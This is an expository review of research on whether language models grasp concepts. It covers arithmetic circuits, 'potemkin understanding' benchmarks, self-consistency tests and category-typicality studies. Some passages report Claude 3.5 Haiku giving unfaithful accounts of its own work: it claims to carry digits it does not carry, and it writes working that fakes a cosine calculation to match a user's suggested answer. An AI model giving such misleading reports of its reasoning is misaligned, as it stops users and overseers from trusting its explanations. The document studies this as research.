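The paper points out that decimal digits also form a generalised helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on, so the idea is less foreign than it sounds. The last digit of a number is its position on a circle of ten, which Haiku's second path works out. A 2024 study, summarised in *Close enough?* (2026), found that other models split the work in a similar way, with some layers approximating the size of the answer and others doing modular arithmetic. *Close enough?* also cites work by Baeumel and colleagues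 that found something closer to the column addition pupils learn. The models they studied had separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number was a single token.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) instead describes a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each make some answers more likely. One unit, for example, favours results from 4 to 6, and the tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05". The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a rule such as "the sum ends in 5" picks out a position on a circle. But some of Haiku's features, such as one for sums that begin with 95, can't be described in terms of circles. A model's method also depends on its designer's choices. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that, in models trained on addition alone, the way numbers were split into tokens determined whether circular codes appeared.

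Questions about months are a good test of what such codes do. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, represents the 12 months in a circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to find the month six months after August, the model converts August to eight, adds six to get 14, and converts 14 to February, although it could instead go halfway round the circle.

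They showed this by transplanting activity between prompts. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer February to a question about months, and activity from "six months after August" made it answer 14 to a sum. The transplants also showed that the model could often add correctly and then fail to convert the total to a month. For example, it gave the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October. But transplanting activity from the month questions it got wrong into a sum still produced the correct total (30 in the October example) 63% of the time. The addition didn't happen in the circle of months, even though that circle was easy to decode.

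The model's addition relied on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It used the same 28 units, about 0.2% of those in one part of one layer, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, explains how the model adds six and eight. On each circle, the model finds the remainder when the total is divided by that circle's period, which is 0 for two and 4 for five or ten. The researchers could change the answer by moving the total to a new position on the circles, but they had to make the circles many times larger than normal. Goodfire calls its account incomplete for that reason.

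The circle of period two separates even totals from odd ones. The question about August contains no numeral for eight or 14, so the model can't be reading parity off a written last digit. This is better evidence that the model represents evenness than success with decimal numerals would be. It doesn't show whether the model relies on the same circle when someone asks if a number is even, or if some marbles can make two equal heaps.

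### Several partial methods at once

Haiku's two paths are an example of what Beckmann and Queloz call parallel mechanisms. A model runs several partial methods at the same time, and their results add up to a score for each possible answer, so no single method has to be sufficient. Several numbers fit the estimate near 92 and several end in 5, but only 95 scores well on both.

The design of the network encourages this, because each layer contains many units that can work side by side and add their results to a shared list of numbers. The design also rules out some simpler methods. Suppose a single unit adds one signal from each of the two numbers and becomes active when the total is positive. To detect every sum equal to five, it would have to respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four signals, so their combined total would also be positive, and at least one of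 them would activate the unit too. The network therefore needs intermediate steps, such as Haiku's feature for the endings 6 and 9.

Beckmann and Queloz see this reliance on many separate mechanisms as a real difference from human understanding, because people tend to look for a few simple principles. They suggest that people need such principles because they can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind, whereas a model can. A model may still have the simple principle as well. They cite studies in which a model had a circuit that correctly followed the form of a logical argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content outweighed it. As a result, the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible. So a model may give a wrong answer even when it has the right method, because it gives that method too little weight.

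### What people report about their own methods

People mix methods too. Someone who carries to add 36 and 57 may add 36 and 59 by adding 60 and subtracting one, and most adults remember that six and nine make 15. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are also unaware of the low-level processes behind their arithmetic, which are probably as strange as helices. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a person's neurons carry the 1, but it doesn't excuse Haiku's mistake. Whatever her neurons are doing, a pupil who carries keeps a 1 in mind between two steps, and Haiku claimed to do the same kind of thing.

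Children can also misreport how they do arithmetic. In 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation. Most of the children began solving some of these too quickly to have added and subtracted, but still said that they had. They described the shortcut only later. People can therefore have ordinary human concepts of number and still misreport their method, so Haiku's report doesn't by itself show that it lacks those concepts.

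A more useful comparison would test whether Haiku's report ever matches its method, as the children's reports eventually did. Researchers could suppress Haiku's features for a number ending in 6, so that it answers 98, and then ask how it got that answer. If it still described carrying, the description would depend on the numbers in the conversation and not on the calculation.

### When the model writes out its working

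When a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answers, those words become part of the text from which it predicts the next token. Later steps can then use the carried 1, as a pupil can use a 1 written on paper. Each small step may still use circles and rules of thumb. But if the next digit depends on the written 1, the system as a whole is carrying, even though no single pass through the network does. A tester could change the written 1 to a 0 and let the model continue. An answer of 85 would suggest that the model was using the written working, and 95 would suggest that it was getting the answer another way.

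In 2025, the Anthropic researchers found cases where Haiku's written working matched its computation and cases where it didn't. One problem required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku found by computing the square root of 64, as its working implied. Another required it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five, but Haiku can't compute that cosine unaided. The user claimed to have worked the answer out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the researchers could see from its features that it had divided the user's 4 by five. When they changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match it, whereas the square root in the first problem stayed the same whatever the user suggested.

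The written 0.8 did lead to the final answer, so a researcher who only altered the working might have judged it genuine. But the working falsely implied that 0.8 came from calculating a cosine. To test written working, a researcher therefore has to check where each step came from as well as whether later steps use it. These were a few prompts on a model that newer ones have since replaced, so they show that both kinds of working occur but not how common either is.

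## Definitions stated correctly and applied wrongly

Claude 3.5 Haiku added correctly but described the wrong method. Models also make the opposite mistake, stating a rule correctly and then breaking it. In exams, teachers usually take a good definition as a sign that a student has the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can't draw the same conclusion about a language model. They named the failure after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

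### Why a few questions are enough for people

The concept of a haiku applies to far more poems than anyone could put in an exam. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

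To state this formally, let $\mathcal X$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f$ that marks each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. Let $\mathcal F_h$ be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of items from $\mathcal X$ such that

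$$f\in\mathcal F_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A person who gets every item in $S$ right must have understood the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every item in $S$ right but its interpretation differs from $f^*$ on some item outside $S$.

As a toy example, suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways, and a model counts groups of vowel letters instead of syllables. The two counts agree on most words, but the model counts "stone" as two because of the silent "e". The table shows who would accept each of two poems as a haiku.

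| Interpretation | Poem A: 5-8-5, without "stone" | Poem B: 5-7-5, with "stone" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | yes |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | yes | no |
| Person who accepts any three lines | yes | yes |
| Model that counts vowel groups | no | no |

Poem A is a keystone set by itself, because either human mistake leads to the wrong answer about it. The model answers correctly about poem A but wrongly rejects poem B.

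Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if models can have exactly the same interpretations as people. A weaker condition is enough, which is that every wrong interpretation the model might have leads to a wrong answer on at least one exam question. The exam would then detect even misunderstandings that no person has, as it would here if it included poem B. Such an exam is hard to write in practice because teachers know from experience which mistakes students make, but nobody has a similar list for models.

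### Thirty-two concepts

To find out whether models pass keystones without understanding, the researchers tested seven of them on 32 concepts. Nine came from game theory, 12 were literary techniques such as haiku and analogy, and 11 were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined each concept. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct, or about 211 out of 224.

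The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In the first, they judged whether examples were instances of a concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and the bias examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as correct. The second task was to generate an example under constraints, such as writing a text about friendship that included dialogue and the word "gravity". The third was to edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

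The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly, scaled so that guessing scores 1. With $a$ for the model's accuracy on those questions and $g$ for the accuracy of guessing,

$$\text{potemkin rate}=\frac{1-a}{1-g}$$

A random guess in the classification task is right half the time, so the scaling doubles the share of wrong answers. The researchers did not scale that share for the other two tasks, which is equivalent to setting $g$ to zero.

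| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall figure of 0.55 for classification therefore means about 27% of the answers were wrong, while 0.40 for the other tasks means 40% were. A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues, with some justification, that the scaling makes the results look worse than they are. But the post halves all three columns, although only the classification column had been doubled.

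In the best-known failure, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to complete the third line of a short poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". It chose "soft", which doesn't rhyme with "out". When asked whether the two words rhymed, it seemed to recognise that they didn't.

Some of the other failures may have little to do with the concept. In game theory, a strategy is strictly dominant if it gives a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other player does. If a model were asked to write a game with such a strategy and a different number for every payoff, repeating a number would break the instructions even if the strategy was strictly dominant. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation question in game theory, but only 18% and 27% of those on biases.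 The editing figures also depend heavily on game theory, which supplied about 80% of the graded edits.

### A longer exam

Few teachers would judge understanding by a definition alone, so Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a larger keystone set, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, which they describe as a modest gain.

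But ten right answers in a row is a strict standard. Someone with an 85% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would meet it about 20% of the time. With a 91% chance, they would meet it about 39% of the time. The simulated models may therefore have been right on most individual questions. Still, the result shows that five correct answers did not guarantee that a model would avoid mistakes on the next ten.

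### Models that reject their own examples

A model that applies a concept wrongly might have its own stable version of the concept, like the vowel counter, or no consistent version at all. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models for five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of examples on which the model's judgement conflicts with its original label, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means the model is no more consistent than guessing.

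The average was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves on 11% of the examples. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. In game theory, Claude contradicted itself slightly more often than it agreed with itself. The reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better, with OpenAI's o3-mini scoring 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04.

Incoherence can't explain DeepSeek-R1's results on psychological biases, although Mancoridis and colleagues infer that the failures reflect incoherence as well as wrong ideas. The model never contradicted its own examples, yet it disagreed with the psychologists on about 41% of its classifications. It may have had a stable but unusual idea of the biases, or its own examples may have been typical and easy to judge while the Reddit posts were hard. Knowing how often the three psychologists disagreed with one another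 would help to decide between these explanations.

A second automated test started with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model got one right, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and later grade its own answers. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. To detect models that approve every answer, the researchers also had each model insert a subtle error into its answers and checked whether it detected the error.

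The average potemkin rate on this test was 0.62, meaning that the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. The researchers call this rate a lower bound, because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer. But it is a lower bound only on errors, not on missing concepts, since a grader can misread an answer about a concept it has. A model might also fail to insert a real error and then correctly find nothing wrong. The two automated tests also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least coherent on the first but had the lowest rate on the second.

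### Whether people do the same

The main objection is that people, too, can get a definition right and the examples wrong. The LessWrong post points out that students memorise definitions and standard problems, and pass exams without understanding much. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats this as an ordinary problem of exam design. An exam should distinguish understanding from rote learning, and a good result should indicate that the student can handle new and counterfactual tasks.

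This objection weakens the claim that no human would answer as the models did, but the errors are still evidence of misunderstanding. A student who can define a concept but can't use it hasn't fully understood it, and we can say the same of a model. It is still unclear whether models misunderstand concepts in ways that humans don't. If they do, exams designed for humans would not be valid tests of a model's understanding.

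Settling that would require a human baseline, which the study lacks. The researchers give examples of mistakes they think people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they chose these examples for that purpose. The critic on LessWrong also guesses that people would do better than the models. An obvious experiment would be to give the same questions to people who had defined the concepts correctly, then compare which questions they got wrong and how many. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala similarly checked their scale for the understanding of algorithms on students before applying it to language models.

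Studies comparing the errors of people and models have had different results. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the right answer changed too. People and models failed in similar ways. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and prompt format, one model matched individual participants' answers as closely as the participants matched their own. Questions designed for people may therefore be a fair test of this kind of reasoning in models.

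On other tasks, models make mistakes that a human exam would be unlikely to detect. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. People also read predictable text more easily, but a person who knew the code would probably not show such a large gap. A teacher would naturally test with likely sentences, and so would overestimate how well GPT-4 could use the code. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

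### Slips and missing concepts

The formal argument treats an interpretation as a fixed function, so every wrong answer counts as a misunderstanding. But a poet who knows exactly what a haiku is can still miscount syllables. The potemkin rate counts both such slips and errors that come from lacking the concept.

GPT-4o's poem could be a slip. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", which end the neighbouring lines, and it suits a line about a cat. The model may have been matching sounds but given too much weight to the wrong lines. It would still have failed to follow ABAB, but that would be a poor reason to deny that it has the concept of rhyme.

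Other errors look more systematic. *CORE* (2025) reports that models that had failed a maths exercise could usually still state the relevant concept correctly. One example is the rational root theorem, which restricts the fractions that can solve certain equations. The solution of $2x-3=0$, for instance, is 3/2, whose numerator divides the constant, 3, and whose denominator divides the number in front of $x$, 2. GPT-4o could state the theorem, but when a problem swapped the roles of numerator and denominator, it followed the familiar pattern and answered wrongly, as a student who had memorised the theorem might.

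One way to tell slips from missing concepts is to give a model help that contains no information about the concept. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examined questions about what characters in stories think. Models often did better when asked directly what a character thinks than when they had to apply that knowledge, but the size of the gap varied widely, and one model showed the opposite pattern on one set of questions. Help in the prompt and further training could each close part of the gap. If a model improves just from being asked to work step by step, it probably had the concept already. Improvement after further training is harder to interpret, because the training may have supplied what was missing.

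Another check is to repeat the question, since a random slip should often disappear on a second attempt, while a misconception should produce the same answer again. But a person who consistently miscounts the syllables in "fire" would also repeat the error, so the tester would need to check syllable counting separately.

### Newer models

All seven models in the original benchmark are well behind those of 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of its define-then-apply tasks on current models. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, had the lowest potemkin rate for classification but tied for the highest for editing. Its best result was in classifying game theory examples, where it got about 9% wrong.

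The closest thing to a retest is Mancoridis and Hitzig's study of self-consistency, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026). They had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, generate material and then judge it, using 491 concepts drawn from exam questions and professional tasks. Two of their tests resemble the 2025 incoherence test. The table converts some of the results to that test's scale by subtracting each agreement score from 1.

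| Model | Incoherence, valid examples | Incoherence, invalid examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| All ten models | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The average of the two overall figures is 0.22, the same as in 2025. The concepts and models were different, so this doesn't show that models have stopped improving. The samples are also too small to tell whether GPT-5.2 is really less consistent than GPT-5. The results do show that such contradictions persisted in much stronger models. When the researchers repeated 200 tests five times each, an average of about 92% of the runs gave the most common verdict, so most of the contradictions were probably not random slips.

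In another test, ten models each had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.40 for agreement with themselves, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. A low score may mean that the model rewrote the question badly, not that it lost track of the concept when solving it.

Consistent models can also be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for performance on a medical exam. An increase of 0.1 in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The comparison covered only ten models, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts would cause mistakes.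 Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's consistency as proof of understanding.

Written reasoning doesn't reliably prevent such errors. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of them deliberately wrong. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a wrong definition that at least one other model rejected. In some of these, a reasoning model filled in a missing part of the definition from its own knowledge and so overlooked the omission. In others, it mentioned the problem in its written reasoning and then dismissed it.

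### What an exam score supports

We can make a narrow prediction from a model's exam score without a theory of how models misunderstand. If a model gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions, we should expect it to get about 95% on another random sample from the same source. This is useful to anyone who needs those questions answered. We already treat other classifiers this way. When a network classifies X-rays accurately, we don't conclude that it understands vision in general.

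To conclude that the model has the concept, we must also assume that the wrong interpretations it might plausibly have would lead it to fail. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let $c$ be our initial probability that a test-taker has the concept, and $s$ the probability that one without it passes. If everyone with the concept passes, then

$$P(\text{has the concept}\mid\text{passes})=\frac{c}{c+(1-c)\,s}$$

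Suppose that $c$ is one half. If only 2% of students without the concept can pass, a pass raises the probability that a student has it to 98%. If half of the models without the concept can pass, a pass raises the probability for a model to only 67%. Teachers can estimate $s$ for students from years of marking. Memorised answers and unfamiliar shortcuts may make $s$ much higher for a model, and we can't work out how much higher from the students' results.

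Testers can lower $s$ by adding questions that target mistakes models are known to make. An exam on rhyme could use unlikely sentences, include a near-rhyme in the wrong line as a distractor, and ask the model to judge its own verses in a separate conversation. A pass would rule out more of the alternatives, though only those the tester had thought of.

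## Everyday categories: objects, similarity and typical examples

Most everyday concepts, unlike rhyme schemes or dominant strategies, have no agreed definition that a tester could mark answers against. Few of us could define "furniture" well enough to settle whether a rug counts, yet we use the word without trouble. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) draws on studies of such categories from the 1970s. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found that membership itself is often a matter of degree. An exam with right and wrong answers can't capture this structure, so researchers have to measure it in both people and models and compare the results.

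### From choices to a map

Psychologists can ask people how typical something is of its category. They can also ask people to list a thing's features, such as "has wings" and "lays eggs", and count how many features two things share. To measure similarity, they can ask people to rate how similar two things are, or show them three objects and ask which is the odd one out.

*VICE* (2022) illustrates the odd-one-out task with a suit, a flamingo and a car. Most people would presumably leave out the flamingo, because the other two are manufactured. To turn such choices into a map, researchers give each object $i$ a list of numbers, $x_i$, and assume that people tend to pair objects whose lists overlap:

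$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ are the pair})=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

The dot product $x_i\cdot x_j$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers:

| Object | Animal | Manufactured |
|---|---|---|
| Suit | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 1.5 |
| Flamingo | 2 | 0 |

The dot product is 1.5 for the suit and the car and 0 for the other two pairs, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that someone will leave out the flamingo. If a participant does so, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to make that choice more likely. For example, it might raise the "manufactured" score of the suit to 1.05 and that of the car to 1.53, which raises the probability to 0.71. The algorithm repeats this over millions of choices, ruling out negative numbers and pushing most of the others to zero. Researchers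 don't decide in advance what the columns represent, but name each one afterwards based on the objects that score highest on it.

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used this method to produce a human map with 49 columns. The map predicted both new choices and typicality ratings, although the task didn't involve typicality. A later human map has 66 columns. The labels listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "food-related", "animal-related", "tubular", "white", "red" and "black".

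No map can predict every choice, because people disagree. Suppose that, given a tomato, a cucumber and a fire engine, 60% of people leave out the fire engine because the others are food, and 40% leave out the cucumber because the others are red. The best a map can do is always predict the fire engine, which is right 60% of the time. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. For THINGS, the collection of objects used in most of this work, estimates of the ceiling are around 67%, while random guessing is right 33% of the time.

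### Maps made from models' choices

THINGS contains 1,854 everyday objects, which can form 1.06 billion triplets. People had already judged about 4.7 million of these. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected the same number of judgements from each of two models. They gave GPT-3.5 the objects' names and definitions, and gave Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. They then used the method designed for people to make a map for each model.

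| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the map in predicting its own source's new choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects the map places in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Columns that match a human column | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The first row shows how well each map predicted further choices from the same source, not how often the models agreed with people. All three maps have 66 columns because the researchers kept that number in the models' maps to match the human one, so the shared number is not a finding.

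The last row is better evidence of likeness, though the standard is lenient. Two columns count as matching if their correlation is above 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. At 0.4, one column accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The models divided some things more finely than people did. GPT-3.5 had separate columns for vegetables and fruit, and for wild animals and livestock. But GPT-3.5 had no columns for colours, and Gemini had none for red or black even though it was given the photographs.

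### Concepts inferred from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied a model's internal activity instead of asking it to choose. They gave Meta's Llama 3 70B a list of definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word defined. The list ended with a new definition and an arrow, and the model had to supply the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, it gave an accepted word 89% of the time. The researchers used the network's activity at the final arrow as its representation of the concept.

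They also checked whether the model was just copying by putting the test definition among the examples, paired with a nonsense label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the real word instead.

To compare these representations with human judgements, the researchers used them to find the two most similar objects in each THINGS triplet and treated the third as the odd one out. This matched people's choices 52.4% of the time, which is 56% of the way from guessing to the ceiling of 67.7%. FastText, an older set of word vectors, got 30% of the way, and a set of vectors that also used dictionary knowledge got 48%, so the large model was only slightly better than the best older method on this test. A model can come closer to human choices, since *Aligning machine and human visual representations across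 abstraction levels* describes an image model, trained on such choices, that gets about 85% of the way to a similar ceiling.

Llama did much better than FastText on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The ratings distinguish similarity from association, so "coffee" and "cup" should score low even though they often appear together. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.78 for Llama and 0.46 for FastText.

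The representations also captured differences within categories. To predict how people would rate animals for size, the researchers subtracted the representation of an ant from that of a whale, and measured how far each animal lay along the resulting direction. They did the same for 52 combinations of a category and a property. The correlation with people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of these, with a median of 0.82. These results show that Llama's activity contains a lot of information about how people compare things, which simple arithmetic can extract.

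### Colour, taste and movement

Ningyu Xu and colleagues also found that Llama's predictions were worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture. This doesn't establish that language models lack concepts of colour, because the people in these experiments had seen photographs. A photograph of a car shows its colour, while a definition of "car" doesn't mention one. This difference probably explains part of the gap, although *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that people's similarity judgements for images and for language have much the same overall structure.

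Gemini saw the photographs, so its lack of a column for red needs another explanation. It may recognise red but not use colour to group objects. Du and colleagues suggest that prompts emphasising properties such as redness could bring models' choices closer to people's. If so, the choices would show which properties a model uses by default, not all the properties it can represent.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales for which human ratings already existed. Some scales measured how pleasant or exciting a word was. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, or through actions with a particular body part. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people at least as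 well as people agreed with each other.

| Kind of scale | All four models: human-level results | GPT-4: human-level results |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the human-level results for senses and movement came from GPT-4. Qihui Xu and colleagues suggest that it benefited from training on images, because its improvement over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on scales closely related to vision. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. On the taste scale, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below the human level, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Training on images probably doesn't explain most of that improvement. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it didn't reach the human level on any sensory or movement scale.

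"Human level" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with personal quirks, and the ratings of any two people have a correlation of $r$. If a model's ratings have a correlation of $m$ with the shared opinion, and its errors are unrelated to anyone's quirks, then

$$\text{correlation between the model and one person}=m\sqrt{r}$$

The model reaches the human level when its correlation with one person equals $r$, the correlation between two people. This requires only $m=\sqrt r$, where $m$ is the model's correlation with the shared opinion. If $r$ is 0.36, a model with an $m$ of 0.6 reaches the human level, even though it accounts for only 36% of the variation in the shared opinion. A model that matched the shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of 0.6 with each person, well above the 0.36 between two people. This may be why all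 four models agreed with individuals about how pleasant words are more closely than individuals agreed with each other. The models may be good at predicting the average opinion, which leaves out individual quirks.

The instructions encouraged such predictions. The prompt for excitement asked how arousing "human beings think each word is", so a model could answer well by predicting people's ratings. The poor results for movement therefore show that the models failed to predict what people would say. Qihui Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because writers rarely describe the movements involved in everyday actions, and because people learn about movement mainly by using their bodies.

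### Whether a robin is closer to "bird"

Shani and colleagues compared more than 40 models with the classic studies of typicality, using 1,049 items in 34 categories. They used the k-means algorithm to sort each model's vectors for the items into groups, then scored how well these groups matched human categories, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning identical groups. The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, scored 0.60, and word vectors that predate large language models did about as well as recent models. A system can therefore match people's broad categories well above chance without being as complex as a chatbot.

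The results for typicality were much weaker. The researchers ranked the items in each category by how close their vectors were to that of the category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this ranking with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models of the kind used in chatbots. These figures come from the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has processed any context. The correlations were even lower in the layers that best separated the categories.

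This is evidence that most of these models don't arrange word vectors by typicality. It is weaker evidence that they lack information about typicality, because nobody asked the models how typical a robin is. Closeness to the word "bird" is also an odd measure of typicality. People write "bird" and "robin" in different contexts, so the vector for even the most typical bird may not be close to the one for "bird". Distance from the average of the vectors for all the birds would be a better measure.

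Comparing a model's vectors can also give different results from asking it questions. When Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, similarities based on its choices correlated with people's at 0.70, while those based on its vectors correlated at 0.42. The vectors came only from the part of the model that processes images, which may explain some of the difference. For Llama 3.1, which reads only text, the two methods gave similar correlations, 0.51 and 0.49.

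### Whether models compress more

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, at the cost of nuance. Their score for a way of grouping $n$ items adds a term for complexity to a term for how spread out each group is. With $|c|$ for the number of items in group $c$ and $\bar x_c$ for the group's average vector,

$$\mathcal L=\log_2 n-\frac1n\sum_c |c|\log_2|c|+\frac1n\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert x_i-\bar x_c\rVert^2$$

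A lower score means a more efficient grouping, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. But k-means, which produced the models' groups, works by minimising the last term. Suppose a model's vectors place four animals along a line, with the robin at 1, the penguin at 4, the salmon at 5 and the trout at 6.

| Groups | Complexity | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: robin and penguin; salmon and trout | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
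| K-means: robin; penguin, salmon and trout | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

K-means scores better than the human categories by grouping the penguin with the fish. This doesn't show that the model itself classifies penguins as fish, or that it has lost the information that distinguishes them. The human categories were always likely to score worse, since nobody designed them to be compact in a model's representation space. The finding about typicality is therefore more informative than the one about compression.

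### Answers that change with the question

If a person has a stable concept of a robin, different tasks should reveal roughly the same structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested this by mapping the same 30 items from both feature lists and similarity choices. A map built from people's similarity choices predicted further choices with 75% accuracy, which was also how often people agreed with each other. The structure was consistent across tasks for people, but it changed with the task for the language models of the time.

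Ningyu Xu and colleagues found that Llama's representations kept nearly the same structure when the examples in the prompt changed. The structure produced by 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97 with the structure produced by 120. But the task was always to name a concept from its definition, so the model could still organise the same concepts differently in another task.

ChatGPT's most general categories also depended on the question. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, studied the version that ran on GPT-3.5. When they asked it directly which categories it used to organise its knowledge, it gave answers from the philosophical literature, which weren't necessarily the categories it used elsewhere. So they asked indirect questions, such as how a monkey differs from a hammer. ChatGPT called the monkey a living organism and the hammer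 an inanimate object. They collected the categories it used consistently across many such conversations.

The main division in the resulting scheme is between abstract and concrete entities, and it divides concrete entities into objects and occurrences. The scheme has a good deal in common with Basic Formal Ontology, which researchers use to organise scientific data. Both include objects that take part in occurrences and have properties, roles and functions. But Basic Formal Ontology has no category for abstract entities, so it lacks the main division in ChatGPT's scheme. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* also found that models organise concepts much as the knowledge base WikiData does.

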